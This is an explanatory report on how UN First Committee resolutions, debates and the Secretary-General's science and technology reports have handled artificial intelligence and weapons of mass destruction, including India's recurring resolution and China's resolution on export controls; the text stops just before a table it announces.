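# Artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in UN General Assembly resolutions and First Committee debates

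## How the First Committee works and the ways AI can be linked to weapons of mass destruction

The United Nations General Assembly is the UN's main deliberative body, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote. Six committees, open to every member, do most of its detailed work. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security. Its subjects include nuclear weapons, landmines, small arms, weapons in space and now military uses of artificial intelligence. It meets for about five weeks each autumn and approves several dozen draft resolutions. The full Assembly, or Plenary, takes the final vote on them, usually in December.

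The Swiss Mission to the UN, in a handbook on Assembly procedure, calls universal membership and "one country, one vote" the basis of the body's legitimacy. Under the same rule, a large majority can form without any state that owns the weapons under discussion, so a vote count means little unless one knows which states cast the votes.

States have never agreed on a definition of artificial intelligence. In *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs uses the term broadly for systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level that seems to require human-like intelligence. This covers both software that sorts missile-warning signals and a chatbot that answers chemistry questions, which relate to weapons of mass destruction in quite different ways.

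### From draft to resolution

A session of the Committee has three phases: a general debate on the whole field, thematic discussions, and an "action phase" for voting. In 2024 the general debate ran from 7 to 17 October and the voting from 1 to 8 November, according to the Committee's report to the Plenary, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024). The provisional timetable in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025) sets out a similar calendar for 2026, with drafts due by noon on 15 October and voting from 30 October.

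Work on a draft can start months before it reaches the Committee. Mexico began consultations in July 2025 on a text about AI in nuclear command systems, later resolution 80/23, and presented it to the Committee at the end of October. To table a draft, or formally submit it to the Assembly, a delegation hands in a signed copy, names the relevant agenda item and attaches a list of initial co-sponsors, according to the UN guide *Action Phase*. UN staff then issue the text as an official document. Other states can still add their names, and a long and varied list of sponsors is an early sign of how the vote will go.

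The Committee divides its thematic discussions and votes into seven clusters: nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, outer space, conventional weapons, other disarmament measures, regional disarmament, and disarmament machinery (the UN's own forums). *Statements from First Committee 2018* (2018) uses the same headings. It comes from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which has monitored the Committee since 2002. AI has no cluster of its own, so anyone researching a state's views on it may have to read statements from several debates. Mexico's draft came up among the nuclear texts, for example, while a delegate worried about AI and pathogens would naturally speak under other weapons of mass destruction.

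In the action phase, the Committee takes up each cluster of drafts in a fixed order. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the chair opened the 2025 voting by announcing four steps: general statements, explanations of vote before the vote, action on the drafts, and explanations of vote afterwards. Each statement could last up to five minutes. Sponsors may introduce their text in a general statement but may not explain their vote on it. Once voting has begun, nobody may interrupt except on a point of order about the voting.

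Explanations of vote are the procedure's best evidence of why states voted as they did. A state may abstain because it finds a text too weak or too strong, and the tally records both as abstentions. A state can also vote yes while stating on the record that it rejects one sentence of the text.

Any delegation can ask for a vote on a whole draft or a single paragraph. If none does, the Committee adopts the draft without a vote, which signals that no state objected strongly enough to request one. Votes on paragraphs can reveal disagreement that the final result does not show. In 2024, the Committee kept operative paragraph 2 of a draft on regional control of conventional arms by 109 votes to 1, with 51 abstentions, then adopted the whole draft by 179 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. On another draft that year, about disarmament and development, five states including France and the United States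 voted against a preambular paragraph, but the Committee adopted the whole draft without a vote.

If a draft would cost the UN money, the Secretariat issues a statement of its budget implications before the vote. Mexico told the Committee that its 2025 draft would cost nothing and would set up no new process.

The texts the Committee adopts are formally recommendations to the Plenary. The same states sit in both, so the Plenary vote usually differs only slightly from the Committee vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists both results. A text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, for example, got 171–3–3 in the Committee and 173–3–3 in the Plenary. Differences of that size probably reflect attendance more than any change of policy. Delegates also sometimes press the wrong button. They can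 tell the Secretariat afterwards how they meant to vote, and the official record then notes their intention beside the original count.

### Reading a document symbol

Every UN document carries a symbol, which readers can use to follow a text from draft to resolution. For example, the draft that became the first resolution on AI in the military domain was A/C.1/79/L.43. According to the United Nations library, "A" stands for the General Assembly and "L" for limited distribution, which in practice usually means a draft. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, gives "C.1" as the First Committee. The number 79 is the session, and adding it to 1945 gives the year it opened, 2024. The number 43 is the document's place in that session's series of limited documents. A revised version would have had "/Rev.1" at the end of its symbol.

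The same text left this trail:

| Symbol | Document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A/C.1/79/L.43 | Draft resolution in the First Committee | 16 October 2024 |
| A/C.1/79/PV.31 | Word-for-word record of the meeting that voted on it | 6 November 2024 |
| A/79/408 | The Committee's report to the Plenary | 15 November 2024 |
| A/RES/79/239 | Resolution 79/239 of the General Assembly | 24 December 2024 |
| A/80/78 | The Secretary-General's report that the Assembly requested | 5 June 2025 |

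The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), and the printed version lists 22 sponsors. The Committee voted separately on 13 paragraphs before adopting the whole draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted it in plenary on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Seven fewer states took part in the plenary vote, so the drop in support is more likely due to lower attendance than to states changing their positions.

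A resolution begins with unnumbered preambular paragraphs, which give the Assembly's reasons and open with words such as "Mindful" or "Recognizing". Numbered operative paragraphs follow, in which the Assembly decides, requests or urges something. A concern about AI stated in the preamble is not a request for action. Delegations bargain for weeks over the operative verbs. "Encourages" is mild, "calls upon" is firmer, and "demands" is about the strongest the Assembly uses.

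### What a resolution can do

Article 11 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to consider the principles of disarmament and to make recommendations to states and to the Security Council. These recommendations are not legally binding, so voting for or against a First Committee text does not change a state's legal obligations.

The General Assembly can, however, instruct the UN's own staff. In paragraph 7 of resolution 79/239, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI and report on them. The report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2025), appeared within six months. In paragraph 9, the Assembly put the subject on its next agenda, which is how a resolution becomes annual.

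The Assembly can also convene talks. In the 2025 successor to that resolution, it decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Such talks often produce no result, but they can lead to a treaty. A resolution of December 2016 convened the conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the following year.

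Votes record states' positions and show when they change. From 2022 to 2025 the Committee adopted its annual text on the illicit trade in small arms without a vote. On 29 October 2026 it adopted the text by 178 votes to 1, with no abstentions and only the United States against, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The vote showed a break with the earlier consensus but did not change any state's obligations.

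Resolutions have their slowest effect through repetition. If nearly all states affirm every year that international law applies to military AI, for example, a government finds it harder to argue otherwise. Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee* describes resolutions as potentially "normative" because they can point to emerging standards of behaviour, and because a text that passes by consensus can identify an area that is ready for a treaty.

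But the group is scathing about how the Committee uses these powers. It calls the body "a resolution-generating machine" that produces "repetitive, redundant resolutions", and it blames governments that send delegates with fixed instructions and do not listen to one another. Much evidence supports the complaint. In 2025, Japan told the Committee that it had submitted a resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons every year since 1994, and Myanmar said it had submitted its own nuclear disarmament text every year since 1995. Neither has brought about nuclear disarmament. The 2025 session produced 63 resolutions and decisions, only 14 of them without a vote, and delegations asked for 160 separate votes on texts or parts of texts.

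Still, the group has judged particular sessions less harshly. In *The First Committee concludes its work for 2024* (2024), it counted a new UN study on the effects of nuclear war among the year's modest but hard-won gains. Repetition also helps anyone tracing an idea through the records, because a new sentence on AI is easy to spot and date when the text barely changes from one year to the next.

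### Weapons of mass destruction and the treaties against them

The Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set the goal of eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but did not define those other weapons. The Commission for Conventional Armaments, a Security Council body that needed to know the limits of its own remit, did so in 1948. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the Commission listed "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons". It also included any weapon developed later with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the others on the list.

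The future-weapons clause classifies weapons by their destructive effect, regardless of how they work or whether a human controls them. An AI-controlled weapon could therefore qualify if it killed enough people, but not merely because it was autonomous. Under this wording, a nerve agent would be a weapon of mass destruction, but software that helped a chemist design it would not itself be one.

No single treaty bans all weapons of mass destruction. Two treaties deal with the possession of nuclear weapons in general. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons for the time being but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 bans nuclear weapons outright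 for its members. It had 74 members in October 2025, none of which had nuclear weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspection body, so nobody routinely checks whether its parties comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, including their use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to verify compliance. The First Committee has separate resolutions on each convention and on keeping such weapons from terrorists, all of which are obvious places to mention AI.

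### Four ways of connecting AI to these weapons

The phrase "AI and weapons of mass destruction" covers at least four claims, which differ in who is at fault and what the remedy would be, though diplomats speak of them as one subject. The example sentences below are invented in the style of a resolution.

One claim is that AI could help someone acquire a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. A model might suggest a toxic molecule, plan its synthesis or help a novice fix a failed experiment. The concern is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, because a nuclear weapon also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice can't supply. A resolution might word the concern this way: "*Concerned* that artificial intelligence may enable persons with little scientific training to produce lethal biological or chemical agents". The claim typically concerns terrorist groups, or states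 violating a treaty, that use civilian AI products.

That creates a problem of jurisdiction, because other parts of the UN handle most questions about civilian AI. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79–57–47 in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A commercial chatbot that gives dangerous advice on pathogens can be outside the clear remit of both the committee that deals with weapons and the one that deals with development.

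Another link is the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack and transmit the decision to use nuclear weapons. This involves weapons that states already have, so acquisition is not the issue. The fear is that an AI system could misread a warning, or leave leaders so little time that their approval becomes a formality. A typical resolution clause on this would read: "*Calls upon* all States possessing nuclear weapons to keep every decision to launch them in human hands". Only nine states could carry out such a request, so their votes on it deserve more attention than the total.

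Some speakers go further and describe AI-enabled weapons as weapons of mass destruction themselves. They usually mean autonomous weapons, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes as systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. One person could in principle launch thousands of them at once. A resolution making this claim could include the sentence "*Recognizing* that swarms of autonomous weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear attack and should be regarded as weapons of mass destruction". Delegates who only call autonomous weapons immoral or unlawful are not making this claim, which relies on the future-weapons clause of 1948 and depends on how many people such a swarm could actually kill.

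Finally, AI can be used against these weapons, in verification or defence. It could search satellite images for hidden facilities, help inspectors to interpret chemical samples or detect an unusual outbreak of disease early. A resolution might read: "*Encourages* the OPCW to study how artificial intelligence could help its inspectors to detect undeclared production". The idea is most attractive for biological weapons, where verification is weakest. Diplomats call a technology dual-use when it can help both to counter weapons and to make them. For example, a model that predicts which molecules are toxic is useful to both an inspector and a poisoner.

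Much of the actual wording is vaguer than these examples, and "proliferation" is the hardest word to interpret. In the 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the Assembly expressed concern about proliferation "including to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". This refers to the spread of the autonomous weapons themselves, though out of context it could be read as a warning about terrorists and biological weapons. Such a phrase is weak evidence that anyone had weapons of mass destruction in mind unless the text or speaker mentions mass destruction or names nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

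## The recurring resolution on science and technology in international security, 1988 to 2025

India brought the subject of new weapons technology to the General Assembly in 1988. It has been on the agenda ever since, as Pankaj Sharma, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, recalled in *Statement by Ambassador (Dr.) Pankaj Sharma* (2019). (The Conference is a separate negotiating forum of 65 states in Geneva.) The agenda item was the earliest and most obvious place for the First Committee to take up AI.

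The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the developments behind the original proposal as the "graduated use of nuclear explosive power", miniaturisation and large-scale computing based on microelectronics, and new fuel and laser technology. Graduated nuclear power means warheads with smaller or adjustable yields, which a commander might be more tempted to use. Smaller components and faster computers can make missiles more accurate and shorten the time needed to process a warning. Supporters of the item argued that these developments were transforming the security environment, and that governments should begin by developing a shared view of the problem.

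The Assembly adopted resolution 43/77 A on 7 December 1988 by 129 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to follow scientific developments, especially those with potential military uses, evaluate their effect on international security and report back in 1990. The resolution banned nothing and asked no state to stop any research, but a government with an expensive weapons programme might have voted against it out of a reasonable fear that critics would use a UN assessment to argue for cancelling the programme.

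India's new draft, the UN General Assembly's *Scientific and technological developments and their impact on international security* (1990), had seven co-sponsors, none of them Western governments: Afghanistan, the Byelorussian Soviet republic, Hungary, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka and Venezuela.

### Two texts and a quarrel over exports

A second resolution soon appeared alongside it, with a title that is easy to confuse with that of India's later one. In *The role of science and technology in the context of international security* (1992), the UN General Assembly told the Disarmament Commission, a UN body that drafts guidelines but does not negotiate treaties, to intensify its work on the subject and send the Assembly specific recommendations. It also asked the Conference on Disarmament to follow up resolution 46/36 L, which had set up the UN's register of arms transfers. The 1993 resolution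 of the same title, 48/67, took note of the work of the Commission's working group and passed by 161 votes to none, with 5 abstentions. The Commission finished its work on the item in 1994 without agreeing on any recommendations.

In 1995 the Assembly adopted India's text, resolution 50/62, by 104 votes to 6, with 53 abstentions, and the other text, resolution 50/63, by 157 votes to none, with 9 abstentions. So about fifty states voted for a general text on science and disarmament but not for India's.

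The dispute was over export controls. Since the 1970s, groups of supplier states had been agreeing among themselves on lists of sensitive goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, the Australia Group in 1985 for chemical and later biological materials, and the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. These groups are informal and not based on a treaty. Each member requires its companies to get a licence before exporting a listed item, and it can refuse one if it suspects that the buyer is building weapons. The lists cover many dual-use goods, such as fermenters, which can be used to make vaccines or grow anthrax, and fast computers, which can model the weather or a warhead.

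India belonged to none of these groups in the 1990s. In the late 1980s it had tried to buy an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but Washington would sell it only a less powerful model, partly for fear that Indian scientists would use the bigger machine for weapons work. In the General Assembly, India argued that all interested states should negotiate the rules for such transfers, and that the rules should apply to everyone without discrimination. Supplier governments had little reason to agree. The states they most wanted to keep certain goods from would have helped negotiate the rules, and requiring everyone's consent would have made a control list slow to write and even harder to update quickly.

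The dispute is relevant to AI because the Cray case was already an argument about computing power and nuclear weapons. In the 1990s states argued over who could buy the hardware, but under this agenda item they did not debate what a machine might be allowed to decide.

### The years without a text

By 2010 a procedural decision had replaced the resolution, and the Assembly adopted one in 2010, 2011, 2013 and 2015. Such a decision is about a sentence long and places the item on the agenda of a later session. It contains no reasons, request for a report or position on any technology, so opponents have nothing to vote against. Sharma's claim that the item had been on the agenda since 1988 is therefore true, but for part of that time the Assembly took only procedural decisions on it.

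The resolution had lapsed during the years when machine learning began to work well on images and speech. In 2014, governments started discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. By the time India revived its resolution, that forum had already taken up the most prominent AI question in disarmament.

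### What the Assembly adopted in 2017

In Sharma's words, India "revamped and re-introduced" the resolution in 2017. The new draft, the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2017), had seven sponsors: Angola, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Brazil, India, Mauritius and Sierra Leone. None of its nine preambular and three operative paragraphs contains the words "artificial intelligence".

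The preamble first states that science can have both civilian and military applications and that civilian progress needs encouragement. It then notes the "keen interest" of states in keeping up with new developments. The next two paragraphs, on trade, appear to be remnants of the old quarrel. One refers to the need to regulate transfers of technology "to address the risk of proliferation by States or non-State actors", and the other to the need to keep exchanging technologies for peaceful uses. Both require respect for "relevant international obligations", and neither mentions supplier groups or a negotiation to replace them.

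India's own position had changed by then. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, and it would join the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, in December 2017 and the Australia Group a month later. India had less reason to attack these regimes when it was joining them, and that was probably the main reason Western states found the new text acceptable.

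Four of the remaining preambular paragraphs list other forums already discussing science and technology, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the OPCW, the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, the UN committee on outer space, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the UN's talks on information technology. Nuclear, biological and chemical matters appear here only through the names of agencies and treaties, and the 2017 draft does not contain the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". The last preambular paragraph calls for a "system-wide assessment" of the effects of accelerating technological change, with "due regard to avoiding duplication".

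The caveat means that any specific sentence on AI in this resolution can be called duplication if each body on the list covers part of the subject. Autonomous weapons fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, toxic molecules under the OPCW and pathogens under the Biological Weapons Convention. AI in nuclear command was the only subject that nothing on the list clearly covered, and the draft does not mention it either.

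In the short operative part, the Assembly invited states to apply science and technology to disarmament, including verification, and to share the results. It also requested a report from the Secretary-General on current developments and their potential impact, with an annex of states' views, and put the item on the next year's agenda. The invitation on verification comes closest to one of the four ways of connecting AI to weapons of mass destruction, the use of AI against such weapons, but it applies equally to other technology, such as better seismometers.

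### How the text changed by 2022 and 2024

The resolution had grown considerably by the UN General Assembly's draft of the same title (2022). The table compares three of the drafts.

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors when tabled | 7 | 18 | 18 |
| Preambular paragraphs | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Operative paragraphs | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Artificial intelligence | Not named | Not named | Not named |
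| Autonomous weapons | Not named | Named in the title of an expert group | Named in the title of an expert group |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Only in names of treaties and agencies | Named as a class, in a clause on non-proliferation | Named as a class, in a clause on non-proliferation |
| Request to the Secretary-General | A report, with states' views annexed | An updated report | An updated report |

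One of the new preambular paragraphs mentions weapons of mass destruction by name. It begins with the rights of states to develop, transfer and use technology for peaceful purposes, and ends with their duty to prevent the proliferation of "all weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery". It reads like a compromise between buyers and suppliers of technology. The paragraph does not link the weapons to any particular technology.

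The 2017 draft noted talks on "emerging technologies" under the conventional weapons convention. In 2022 the Assembly also recalled "the discussions and progress" of that convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The 2022 reference is the closest any of the three drafts comes to naming AI. It is four paragraphs away from the reference to weapons of mass destruction, and the Assembly did not connect the two.

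A new operative paragraph called on states to "remain vigilant in understanding new and emerging developments" that could imperil international security, and to talk to experts from industry, research and civil society. Neither request requires states to do much more than pay attention. Other additions encouraged the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, a panel of outside advisers, to continue its discussions, and encouraged states to hold seminars and exhibitions. Sharma traced the paragraph on seminars to a one-day event in Geneva in August 2019. The UN's disarmament research institute organised it, and Germany, India, Qatar and Switzerland paid for it.

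The resolution also stopped asking for states' views. In 2017 the Assembly wanted them attached to the Secretary-General's report, and India (2020) still described this as one of the resolution's uses. By 2022 the Assembly requested only an updated report, so governments could no longer rely on this resolution for an invitation to put their views on AI and nuclear or biological weapons on the UN record. The separate resolution on military AI provided such an invitation in 2024.

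The UN General Assembly's resolution of the same title (2023) added one substantive update, a reference to a decision by the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to work towards a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments. The following year's version (2024) repeated the 2023 text almost word for word, with new session numbers and an updated reference to the latest report. It dropped the dates of the autonomous weapons talks but kept a mention of discussions held at the Conference on Disarmament "in 2023". Between those two sessions, hundreds of millions of people were using AI chatbots, and several governments had published warnings about AI and biological weapons.

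There is a case for not naming AI in the resolution. "New and emerging developments in science and technology" covers AI, gene editing and later technologies, so the phrase does not go out of date. The Secretary-General's reports under the resolution could also deal with AI in detail without the Assembly asking. But no government has ever had to take a position on AI to support this text. A state could sponsor it for nine years running without saying anything about whether a chatbot might help someone make a nerve agent.

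### What India said when it presented the text

India was more specific in its speeches than in its drafts. In its 2020 statement, it warned that biology, chemistry, computing, engineering and other fields were converging, with a risk of "malicious use, including by non-State actors and terrorists". It then cited the 2016 review of Security Council resolution 1540, a binding 2004 resolution that requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. According to that review, rapid advances in science and commerce were making this harder.

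India's speech introducing the resolution, given more than two years before ChatGPT's release, mentions computing, biology, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in a single paragraph. India did not name AI until three paragraphs later, in a list of the topics in the Secretary-General's latest report. The passage is still a fairly clear early example of the worry that new technology could help someone acquire such weapons, and it suggests that India left this worry out of the draft deliberately, or was at least comfortable with the omission.

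Four years later, India (2024) listed AI with biosciences and material sciences as fields that bring benefits and "may also pose challenges to global peace and security". This was vaguer than its 2020 statement. In both speeches India called for effective regulation of dual-use transfers, "keeping in mind legitimate defense requirements of all States". India has long made this reservation in its arguments about exports.

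India (2025) presented the 2025 draft, A/C.1/80/L.21, with the familiar references to civilian and military applications, the accelerating pace of change, the system-wide assessment and the annual report, which it called the UN's "flag-ship product" on the subject. It did not mention AI. India also dropped the phrase about legitimate defence requirements from its speech, but it still demanded that states regulate dual-use transfers effectively and supported technology transfer "where possible".

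India also said that when companies and national programmes develop a technology, governments cannot easily control it through agreements with one another. Many people who work on AI regulation would agree. For new technologies, India preferred flexible arrangements, including "soft law", meaning commitments that are not legally binding. This preference suggests that the resolution is mild not only as a concession to the great powers but also because India, its main author, does not seem to want anything much stronger.

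### Sponsors and consensus

The Assembly adopted the modern text without a vote every year from 2017 to 2025. It first did so on 4 December 2017, as resolution 72/28 (UN General Assembly voting record for *Role of science and technology in the context of international security*, 2017). In 2024, India told the Committee that the text had been adopted by consensus every year since. Reaching Critical Will records that the Committee and the Plenary both adopted the 2025 text without a vote, and that it became resolution 80/22.

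The sponsors changed as much as the vote. The first version had seven, all from Africa, Asia and Latin America. By October 2020 the draft had 21 sponsors at tabling, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to the UN General Assembly. Counting states that joined later in the session, there were 43 sponsors in 2023 and 44 in 2024. In 2024 Israel and Germany were sponsors alongside Nicaragua and Venezuela, an uncommon combination for a disarmament text.

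None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty appears on any of these sponsor lists. The only nuclear-armed sponsors were India itself and, in 2023 and 2024, Israel. The five let the text pass, which is weaker than endorsing it. In 2025 France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran asked to explain their positions on it, so the consensus had reservations.

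Other texts from the same sessions suggest that India's resolution keeps its consensus by staying general. States could agree every year that technology was moving fast, but they divided when a draft specified the technology, and much more sharply when it specified the weapons. In 2024 the Committee adopted India's text without a vote on the same day that it held a series of paragraph votes on the new resolution about AI in the military domain. In 2025 India's text became resolution 80/22, and the next resolution, Mexico's on AI in nuclear command systems, drew eight votes against and 44 abstentions in the Committee. The list attached to Guterres (2026), *Letter dated 5 January 2026 from the Secretary-General of the United Nations*, includes India's resolution among those that refer to the Conference on Disarmament, an uncontroversial institutional reference.

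India's text did keep the reports coming, and India credits the resolution and the reports with helping the Disarmament Commission to discuss emerging technologies. World leaders also supported the reports in the Pact for the Future, the broad declaration they adopted at the UN in September 2024. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)* tracks the commitment that the Secretary-General will continue to inform states about new technologies through this series. The reports would therefore have some political backing even if the resolution one day failed.

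### The resolution on new types of weapons of mass destruction

A much older resolution, against "new types of weapons of mass destruction and new systems of such weapons", seems from its title to be a better place for AI. The Assembly votes on it roughly every three years. The Soviet Union introduced the idea in 1975, and Belarus has been the main sponsor since the Soviet Union broke up. The resolution is based on the future-weapons clause of 1948. The Assembly asks the Conference on Disarmament to keep the matter under review and, when necessary, to recommend negotiations on a specific new type of weapon.

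In principle, anyone who thinks that swarms of autonomous weapons belong in the same class as nuclear weapons could already use that procedure. A state would have to persuade the Conference that such a swarm was an identifiable type of weapon and could kill on the necessary scale. The Conference would then recommend talks. But it works by consensus, so a single objection could stop the proposal. Its members include all nine nuclear-armed states, and it has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

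AI does not seem to have been seriously raised under this resolution. The text deliberately avoids naming technologies, and it has led to no negotiation on autonomous weapons or any other use of AI. Delegates may well have mentioned AI in passing when they spoke on the resolution, but any such remarks did not change what the Assembly adopted. The resolution came closest to the subject in 2022, when India's text referred to discussions in "subsidiary body 5" of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. That working group's remit included the agenda item on new types of weapons of mass destruction, so at least one group of diplomats discussed emerging technology under that heading.

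The lack of interest is understandable because the resolution covers only new types of weapon. It therefore excludes AI advice on culturing a pathogen and the use of AI in existing nuclear arsenals. Only the claim about autonomous swarms fits, and governments were already discussing those weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The resolution was not among the 2025 drafts, which is consistent with its three-year cycle.

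### China's resolution on peaceful uses

The dispute over export controls resumed in 2021, when a new sponsor, China, tabled a resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 76/234. It adopted further versions in 2022 and 2024, each time over the opposition of the United States and most of its allies.

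The most recent of these, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), is far more explicit about weapons of mass destruction than India's text. It calls the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security, and recalls the three main treaties. Its main subject, however, is export restrictions. The Assembly noted "with concern the undue and increasing restrictions on exports" of materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, especially to developing countries. It also criticised attempts to impose unilateral coercive measures "through non-proliferation control arrangements", a diplomatic term for the supplier groups.

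In three operative paragraphs, the Assembly urged states to promote peaceful cooperation and not to keep restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken", encouraged more dialogue, possibly leading to guiding principles, and put the item on the agenda for 2026, which is why no such text came up in 2025. A state that wants to keep its controls can rely on the words "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations".

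China's case has a basis in law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its parties a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear purposes, and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. Many developing countries gave up these weapons partly in return for access. Yet a government that has kept its commitments can find a fermenter or a machine tool on a control list drawn up by a group it does not belong to. A ministry abroad can then refuse the sale without giving a reason, and the government has nowhere to appeal. The resolution's demand that such arrangements be "transparent and inclusive" responds to this fair complaint, which explains why support for the text goes well beyond China's allies.

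Opponents can appeal to the same treaties, which forbid parties to help anyone acquire the banned weapons. States ordinarily meet that obligation by checking exports. Resolution 1540 goes further and obliges every state to have effective export controls. Supplier governments add that licensing makes trade easier, since a company will sell a sensitive machine more readily if someone has checked the buyer. They also see a political purpose in the text, because China is itself the target of many controls and benefits from a resolution that describes them as "undue", whether or not the resolution helps developing countries.

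The Assembly did not settle the important question of who decides whether a restriction is undue. The question is hardest for biology, where a supplier that doubts a buyer's intentions has no neutral inspectors to ask. China can rightly argue that this lets a rival block a purchase on suspicion alone, and the supplier can rightly reply that without inspectors a licence is one of the few checks available. An inspection system would help more than loosening or tightening export lists.

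The text does not mention AI, though by 2024 AI was central to the export dispute between the two largest powers. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Its reasons included their use in AI and supercomputing and the risk that they would help China develop military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. Such chips are plainly "technology" under China's resolution, and Beijing regards most of their uses as peaceful. A vote on the resolution was therefore partly a vote on controls that Washington had justified by linking computing power to weapons of mass destruction, much as it had with India's supercomputer in the 1980s.

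The resolution is less well suited to AI that is only software. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but anyone can download a model its developer has published, without an exporter applying for a licence. Those worried about access to such AI and those worried about its misuse would both need rules that neither China's resolution nor the supplier groups were designed to provide.

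## What the Secretary-General's science and technology reports say about AI, since 2018

The reports that the General Assembly requests through India's resolution have covered AI from the beginning, though the resolution itself has rarely mentioned it. Secretary-General António Guterres promised the first of these reports in his *Report of the Secretary-General on the work of the Organization*, where he listed "autonomous weapons, artificial intelligence and cyberthreats" among the risks of new technology. He issued the first one in July 2018 as A/73/177, and another has followed every year. The eighth, A/80/237, is dated 22 July 2025, and the ninth is due by 31 August 2026.

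The resolution mentioned AI for a time. In a revised draft from autumn 2018, India and its co-sponsors welcomed the first report and listed the technologies in it, starting with "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems". The list only described the report's contents, and it was gone by 2023. The Assembly also no longer "welcomes" the report but "takes note" of it, a less approving phrase.

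### How a report is put together

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, part of the UN's permanent staff, prepares the text of each report, and the Secretary-General submits it to the Assembly. Governments do not negotiate the text, so a nuclear-armed state cannot bargain to have a sentence removed, as it could try to do with a resolution. It also does not have to accept what the sentence says.

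The modern reports come out every summer, which leaves much less time for preparation than their 1990 predecessor had. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, a consultative meeting in May 1989 chose five fields for that study: nuclear, space, materials and information technology, and biotechnology. Outside experts wrote a paper on each. Scientists, strategists and diplomats from more than 20 countries then discussed the papers for four days in Sendai, Japan, and the report went to the Assembly in October 1990.

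The list of fields has also changed. The 2018 report covered AI and autonomous systems, biology and chemistry, missiles and missile defence, space, electromagnetic weapons and materials. By 2020 there was also a chapter on digital technologies, and by 2024 one on drones and other uncrewed systems. Nuclear technology, which was listed first in 1990, no longer has a chapter. Nuclear weapons come up under missiles or space instead, so there is no obvious place for a passage on AI in nuclear command.

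Three of the United Nations reports, all titled *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2020, 2024 and 2025), show how the treatment of AI developed. Each covers topics from gene editing to railguns in 17 to 20 pages. A typical chapter describes recent developments and then lists the treaties and UN bodies that deal with them. Each report also has a general part, which covered the effects of new weapons on security and on civilians in 2020, the convergence of technologies in 2024, and international cooperation in 2025.

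Only the first two reports came with replies from governments. India's first UN draft of 2018 still called for an annex of replies, but in 2019 the Assembly requested only an "updated report", and the UN lists no replies for 2020 or later.

Published research became the reports' main visible source. About a third of the 36 footnotes in the 2025 report cite UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and others cite think tanks, scientific journals and an AI company. This probably made the reports more technically detailed. But readers often cannot tell who holds a view, because the drafters write that "concerns have been raised" or attribute an argument to "many States". Individual governments' opinions on AI and weapons of mass destruction are easier to find in the separate 2025 report on military AI, which the Secretary-General compiled from states' submissions.

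The table shows how much space each of the three reports gives to the main links between AI and these weapons.

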